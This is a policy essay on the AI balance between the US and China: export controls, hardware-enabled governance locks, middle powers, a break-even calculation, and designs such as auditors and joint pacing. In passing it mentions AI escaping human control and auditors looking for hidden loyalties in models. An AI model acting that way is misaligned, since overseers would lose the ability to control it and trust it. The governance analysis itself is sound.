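The American government influences the gap with China mainly by deciding which chips China can buy. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has plenty of engineers, so chips are one of the few inputs an adversary can withhold.

A developer short of chips can run fewer experiments, train only smaller models and serve fewer customers, which leaves it less revenue to spend on its next generation of models. Relaxing export controls reverses these effects, and it can also take chips away from the leader when factories are already working at capacity. If American developers had 10 million chips and Chinese developers had 1 million, diverting 1 million chips from American buyers to Chinese ones would cut the ratio from 10:1 to 4.5:1.

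The US government has both tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power by the measure used in the rules, and that the government would take 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which it would consider licences case by case. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States, and could ship China at most half the volume they sold to American customers. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China remained blocked.

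Policy in late 2026 therefore included both a route for selling China some older chips and recently tightened limits on renting newer ones in other Asian countries.

Nvidia and other opponents of strict controls argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. If China succeeded, the United States could no longer cut off its supply. Beijing seems to want this independence, since in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. Controls may therefore widen the gap between the two countries for several years and narrow it later. Someone who expects one side to gain a decisive advantage soon will care mainly about those first years, but the later narrowing may matter more in a long contest.

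Controls can also alarm the country they hold back. In summer 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, cut off sales to stop Japan's expansion in Asia. The Japanese navy had reserves for perhaps two years, and Japan's leaders decided to fight before the oil ran out. China is in a much better position, because its armed forces can operate without the latest Nvidia chips and it can make some chips of its own. But if China's government thought the controls were about to give its rival a permanent advantage, it would have a similar reason to act early, and Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, is close to China.

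People who want to support China as the weaker side, but worry about making it dominant, would do better to rent it computing power than to sell it chips, because a data centre's owner can end a rental contract but nobody can take back a chip once it is in China. The rules tightened in 2026 restrict renting, which is the more reversible kind of support.

### Hardware that could guarantee a balance

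If chips can widen or narrow the gap, they might also hold it steady. Engineers have proposed building limits into the chips so that two governments wouldn't have to trust each other's promises.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described two such designs in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Under offline licensing, a chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until it received a new digital licence. With a "fixed set", chips could communicate quickly within a small group but only slowly with chips outside it. The owner could use them to run existing models, but would struggle to link thousands of them to train a very large one. Such chips could give a country the benefits of AI without helping it much to develop frontier models.

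In a January 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin proposed that large AI chips should keep running only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. This would allow a worldwide pause in an emergency, but it would freeze the gap between countries instead of closing it.

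Other proposals call for sharing AI capability. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries and keep the means of building dangerous systems from spreading. He modelled the idea on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted safeguards. A poorer country might gain a good deal from such an arrangement, but a great power would still have to accept that the owners of the chips could stop sharing.

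The automatic degradation that Patell and Guest consider could apply to a country's own AI systems, but the country could train new ones without the lock, so the mechanism would also have to treat building unlocked systems as a violation. Patell and Guest think simple limits, such as confining a weapon to a certain area, may be harder to trick and easier to agree on.

These schemes face practical problems. A government that has a chip in its own laboratory can spend years trying to defeat the lock. Each side will also suspect the other of hiding a switch in the hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Chinese factories would have to build the same locks into their chips. Older chips would remain outside the system, but if the world's computing power doubled every year, they would make up only an eighth of the total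 after three years.

Progress in AI has also weakened some of the designs. Limits on communication between chips are most effective when a developer trains one huge model on text. They are less effective against reinforcement learning, which is increasingly used, because copies of a model can attempt problems separately on loosely connected chips. Hardware guarantees are therefore more promising as part of an agreement verified by inspections than as a replacement for one. Their designers would also have to divide the keys among several parties, because a single party that could switch off the world's chips would already be dominant.

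### What middle powers can do

People who want to restrain the United States without strengthening China could support middle powers. None of these countries has a frontier developer on the scale of OpenAI or DeepSeek, but several have started programmes for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run without another country's permission.

| Country or bloc | Programme | Announced scale |
|---|---|---|
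| European Union | AI gigafactories | €20 billion for up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each |
| South Korea | Chip purchases by the government and large companies | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with American partners | 5 gigawatts |
| Canada | Sovereign computing strategy | C$2 billion over five years |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years |
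| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million |

Anthropic's order for $30 billion of computing from Microsoft was 24 times the size of India's five-year programme. The Korean, Emirati and European plans are large enough to train good models, but Nvidia would supply most of the chips. A country that owns its data centres can keep hospitals and ministries running if a foreign AI company cuts it off, but it would still need the US government's permission to expand those data centres.

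Korea's programme shows how hard it is to define a sovereign model. The government held a contest to choose companies to build a national model from scratch. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, a leading Korean technology company, after finding that part of its entry used trained parameters from Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme instead chose to build a model for South-East Asian languages on top of Qwen. This cost far less than training one from scratch and produced a useful model sooner.

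A country that aligns with one side gets better chips and perhaps military protection, but its ally can change the terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 partners buy AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries, including Switzerland and Poland, a NATO member. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect, so these countries avoided the caps through an American decision in which they had no vote.

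Buying from both sides avoids some of this dependence. Kaufman and colleagues expect states of middling strength to hedge like this, cooperating with a potential hegemon while encouraging others to resist it. Mixing suppliers is easy with models, since a company can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, but much harder with infrastructure. G42, the Emirati company behind the Abu Dhabi campus, had to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

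Middle powers have more influence over the inputs to AI than over AI itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If the Netherlands and South Korea acted together, they could slow both the United States and China, which they could not do by building their own language models.

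They have never used this power independently. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China largely at America's request, and both countries depend on the United States for defence. The leader could also offer one of them a separate deal, as Qin did with its neighbours. A joint policy would be easier to sustain if the countries asked both great powers for something limited, such as inspections of their largest data centres in return for continued supplies. The countries would have to agree on it while the leaders still needed their machines and memory, because AI that could design replacements would end the two countries' influence.

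## Weighing the risk of dominance against the risk of rivalry

Supporting a weaker developer or country can make a dominant party less likely but a disaster more likely. Whether the support is worth giving depends on how much each likelihood changes, how a dominant party would behave, and how bad each outcome would be. Nobody has measured any of these, so the numbers in the following calculation are only illustrative.

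### The break-even calculation

Let f be the fall in the chance of dominance that the support brings about, and r the rise in the chance of disaster. Let q be the chance that a dominant party would abuse its position, A the loss if it did, and X the loss from a disaster. Support is worth giving when

f × q × A > r × X.

Suppose that support cuts the chance of dominance from 30% to 20% and raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 7%, and that abuse and disaster would be equally bad. Then f is ten percentage points and r is two, so support is worthwhile only if q is above 20%. If q is 30%, support lowers the chance of abuse by three points, more than the two points it adds to the chance of disaster, but if q is 10%, it lowers the chance of abuse by only one point. Someone who accepts the optimists' estimate that a ruler with superintelligence has a 1–10% chance of turning out very badly would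 therefore not give this support.

| Change to the example | Support pays if the chance of abuse is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| Abuse is twice as bad as a disaster | 10% |
| A disaster is three times as bad as abuse | 60% |
| People can undo half of all abuse at little lasting cost | 40% |
| Support cuts the chance of dominance by three points instead of ten | 67% |
| Support cuts the chance of dominance by one point | It never pays |

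If a disaster is at least five times as bad as abuse, supporting the weaker developer isn't worthwhile, even if a dominant one would certainly abuse its power. This applies to people who expect a disaster to kill everyone and a dominant developer to be no worse than an ordinary bad government. Those who fear a permanent and cruel tyranny may think abuse would be worse than a disaster.

A small customer changes the risks of dominance and rivalry by tiny amounts, but the threshold for worthwhile support depends only on the ratio of the two changes, so it can be the same for her as for a government. Support is least worthwhile when it goes to a rival that makes the leader move faster but cannot restrain it, perhaps because the leader's owner supplies the rival's chips.

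The formula treats a kind dominant party as harmless, which Pettit would reject. If living at anyone's mercy is itself a loss one-tenth as large as the loss from abuse, the threshold in the original example falls from 20% to 10%.

Uncertainty about the other numbers matters more. If support could cut the chance of dominance by 5 to 15 points and raise the chance of disaster by 1 to 4, the threshold could be anywhere from 7% to 80%. Most people's guesses about how a dominant party would behave probably fall in that range, so they can't use the calculation to decide what to do until they have better estimates of what their support would change.

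### Forethought's case against a single project

The fullest published attempt to weigh these dangers is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar. They consider whether the United States should merge its AGI projects or close all but the leading one. Either step would go much further than declining to help a runner-up, but it would involve the same trade-off. They compare having one project with having several in terms of racing, concentration of power and information security, but they don't quantify these factors.

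A merger would end the race between American companies. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit might be modest, because regulation could also slow that race and because competition gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an example of competition's benefits from hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that some recruits may name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

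Pooling American computing power might lengthen the lead over China and leave more time to pause. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment, however large its lead.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have no American competitor able to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. It would also become more closely tied to the government, since several companies could not all be equally close to one president. The government could require the project to share its models and limit its activities, but Forethought points out that the project could abandon these policies more easily than practices it needed to survive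 competition.

One project would probably be harder to steal from than several, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might start trying to steal its models sooner. If the government expanded it greatly, it might also have more people who could leak secrets than the separate projects would. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, three companies with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000.

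They conclude that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear, but their best guess is that it would be net bad because it would concentrate power. Several things would change their minds, including evidence that only a single project could be secure enough, that regulation couldn't restrain the companies, or that China wouldn't speed up in response. They estimate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at below 10%, and acknowledge that many people think it is higher.

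Events since 2024 have weakened one part of their case and strengthened another. They thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful effects of racing, but two years later the companies have agreed only to the voluntary White House accord. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how a government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. If a single project closely tied to the government had built all of America's frontier AI, there might have been no independent company to refuse the government's terms.

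### Objections to the paper, and the replies

Commenters objected that each extra project is another chance of disaster. Davidson replied that one responsible project might also save the rest, for example by sharing a reliable way to align AI, or by showing that ordinary training makes AI seek power. He thought the world would be safer with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it. One critic doubted that companies would hand such valuable secrets to their competitors. Davidson accepted that several projects could become more dangerous than one once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

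Davidson apparently also wrote a later comment, in which he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. This fits the break-even calculation, because a second project ends a monopoly while a sixth adds little restraint.

Another critic argued that thieves need only break into the worst-protected project. If an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project, and a 33% chance against each of three when it divides its effort, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 70%. Davidson and Hadshar answered that what matters is whether security is good enough, and they expected the government to be able to protect two to five projects against even very capable state hackers. Suppose this protection cut the chance of theft to 5% per project. Three projects would then face a combined risk of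 about 14%, which is higher than the 5% for one project but far below the critic's 70%.

Some commenters expected a merger to slow AI down considerably, and one thought this was the most important argument for merging. The paper treated slower American progress mainly as a drawback, because it could shrink the lead over China. The reply accepted that wanting to slow down was reasonable, but favoured doing so for specific safety work rather than through bureaucracy. The historical evidence on whether centralising research slows it is ambiguous. The Manhattan Project was fast, but there had been almost no earlier Western effort to compare it with. Fusion research slowed after funders concentrated on one reactor design, although the materials and electronics of the time may have been the real obstacle.

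The answer also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. A commenter who thought this likely argued that the quality of the first project to succeed would matter far more than the number of projects. Davidson and Hadshar replied that a merger might worsen the race with China and so make loss of control more likely too. They also replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. In the formula, the first reply lowers r and the second raises A.

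One critic doubted that a single project would keep its AI to itself, since it could earn enormous profits by charging monopoly prices. But the project could earn those profits from its weaker models while using its best ones to strengthen its position.

### Designs that don't require more developers

Forethought concludes that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Several proposals are meant to lower one danger without raising the other.

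| Design | What it mainly lowers | What could go wrong | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project with many licensed sellers | Racing within one country | The project favours some sellers or ignores its limits | Courts and a regulator independent of the project |
| A duty to share internal models | The chance of dominance | Trailing developers speed up | Inspectors who can see what staff use |
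| Models that obey the law above their owner | The chance of abuse | Those in power change the law | A body that inspects training and approves changes |
| Outside auditors | Disaster and abuse | Auditors have no power, or are too scarce | A government that can block a model |
| Joint pacing | The chance of disaster | The leader's advantage becomes permanent | Legislators, and inspectors abroad |

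### One project with many sellers

Davidson and Hadshar's paper led to a proposal for a "Pre-Training Project" that would carry out the first, largest stage of training and test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. The law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. The project would have no American rival to race against, and it couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying.

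However, the sellers would depend completely on the single project. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* describes how Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude in mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Windsurf could still use other developers' models, but a seller under a single project would have no alternative.

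A law could require the project to serve every seller on equal terms, but sellers could enforce it only if a court were willing to rule against a project the government relied on. If each seller held its own copy of the model, the project couldn't take it away, but thieves would have more places to steal the model from. The project would also keep AI agents for its own research, so it would still hold the most dangerous advantage.

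### A duty to share internal models

Cotra's proposal to make companies sell any model they use internally would reduce that advantage. The essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* proposes a narrower rule requiring companies to offer such models to researchers at rival laboratories. If Anthropic built the best coding model, Google DeepMind could use it to build a better model for scientific research. Anthropic would then gain less from automating AI research, and each company would have a reason to leave some of that expensive work to the others.

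Companies currently do the opposite. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, when OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before GPT-5's release.

The essay concedes that sharing would probably speed up AI progress at first by bringing trailing companies back into the race. Companies would still want better coding models because customers pay for them. A company might get around the rule by giving its rivals a weakened version or charging them an absurd price. An inspector could check for weakened versions by giving the same unannounced tasks to the staff's model and the rivals' model, but would need access to the company's internal systems to know which model its staff were using.

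As AI sped up research, the same delay in getting access to the best models would put outsiders further behind. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model. In June 2028, the best internal AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast, while a model three months older makes it twice as fast, which leaves outsiders at a disadvantage of 1.4 to 1. By February 2029, the figures are 84 and 9, and the disadvantage is about 9 to 1. The essay is mainly about giving access to outside safety researchers, who could use it to check the leader without entering the race.

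The strictest version would require companies to release a model to the public before using it for their own AI research. *Beware delaying public deployment* favours this rule for models that could nearly or fully automate such research. It criticises Anthropic for using Claude Mythos internally from February 2026 while keeping it from the public for at least four months. It acknowledges that wider access could speed up other developers' research and, at least in the short term, help people misuse AI.

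Davidson and Hadshar suggest a weaker limit, under which the leader would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more chips. Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold gap equals about 27 months of such improvements, or less if training budgets are also growing. The rule would do little about today's gaps of a few months, but it would limit how far ahead a leader could get.

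### Models that put the law above their owner

An AI trained to refuse illegal orders, even from its owner, would make it harder for a dominant party to abuse its power. Inside a government, such models could replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* also proposes giving Congress a say over major government uses of AI, loosely modelled on how the Senate confirms senior officials.

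In the original example, supporting a weaker developer would no longer be worthwhile if law-abiding models cut the chance of abuse from 30% to 10%. But as with Anthropic's constitution, outsiders could rely on this safeguard only if someone independent inspected the models the developer uses internally.

The design protects people better from a company than from a government, because a government with a compliant legislature can make its abuses legal, while a company can't change the law by itself. Even without a new law, a model can refuse only what existing law forbids, and Amodei complained that the law permitted too much surveillance.

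### Auditors who can stop a model

Outside auditors could lower both dangers, because people who test a model for unsafe behaviour can also look for hidden loyalties. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor was hoping in September for a November hearing.

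Without a power like that, an audit may change little. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines an OpenAI framework in which a government agency would test each model before release but couldn't block it. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An auditor who detects 80% of dangerous models but can stop only a quarter of those would prevent 20% of dangerous releases.

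Auditors also need independence and access. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal that evaluators have no financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Zvi writes that they haven't fully kept this promise, partly to protect trade secrets.

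A shortage of auditors could strengthen the leading developers. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the newsletter writer amuse compares the danger to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by requiring continuous assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, but a fast-growing challenger would face the full requirements just as it became able to restrain the leader.

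### Joint pacing

An agreement on pace would let developers do more safety work without falling behind their rivals. In Holland & Knight's example of a checkpoint, a developer whose model can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate could not continue until the model passed specified safety tests. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to put such limits into law. His plan includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

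InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and plans to try a 14-day wait before using an advanced model in AI research. This wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone, as one would expect from a company that fears losing its place. He also warned that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would endanger the public.

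Others hope that the industry can act before Congress does. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for the laboratories to negotiate a common pacing framework immediately, with third parties to verify it. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* suggests a self-regulatory body, like those in finance, that could require experts to test a model before its release. Such a body could start sooner than a government agency, but its largest members might write rules that suit themselves. Any agreement among competitors would also still face the antitrust dispute.

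In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They would prepare for it now but apply it only once automated AI research passed an agreed danger threshold. They also want to avoid rules that put cautious developers at a disadvantage, or a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. A 90-day wait for only the most capable models would let a developer three months behind the leader almost catch up.

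An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei therefore proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and ending its remote access to data centres, so that American companies can slow down without being overtaken. Widening the gap between the two countries would reduce the danger of a hurried race, but it would also make American dominance more likely. Inspections agreed with China could slow both sides without widening the gap, but they would be much harder to arrange.

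Pacing could also strengthen the case for supporting weaker developers. If a common rule cut the extra risk of disaster in the original example from two percentage points to half a point, support would be worthwhile whenever the chance of abuse was above 5%, rather than 20%.
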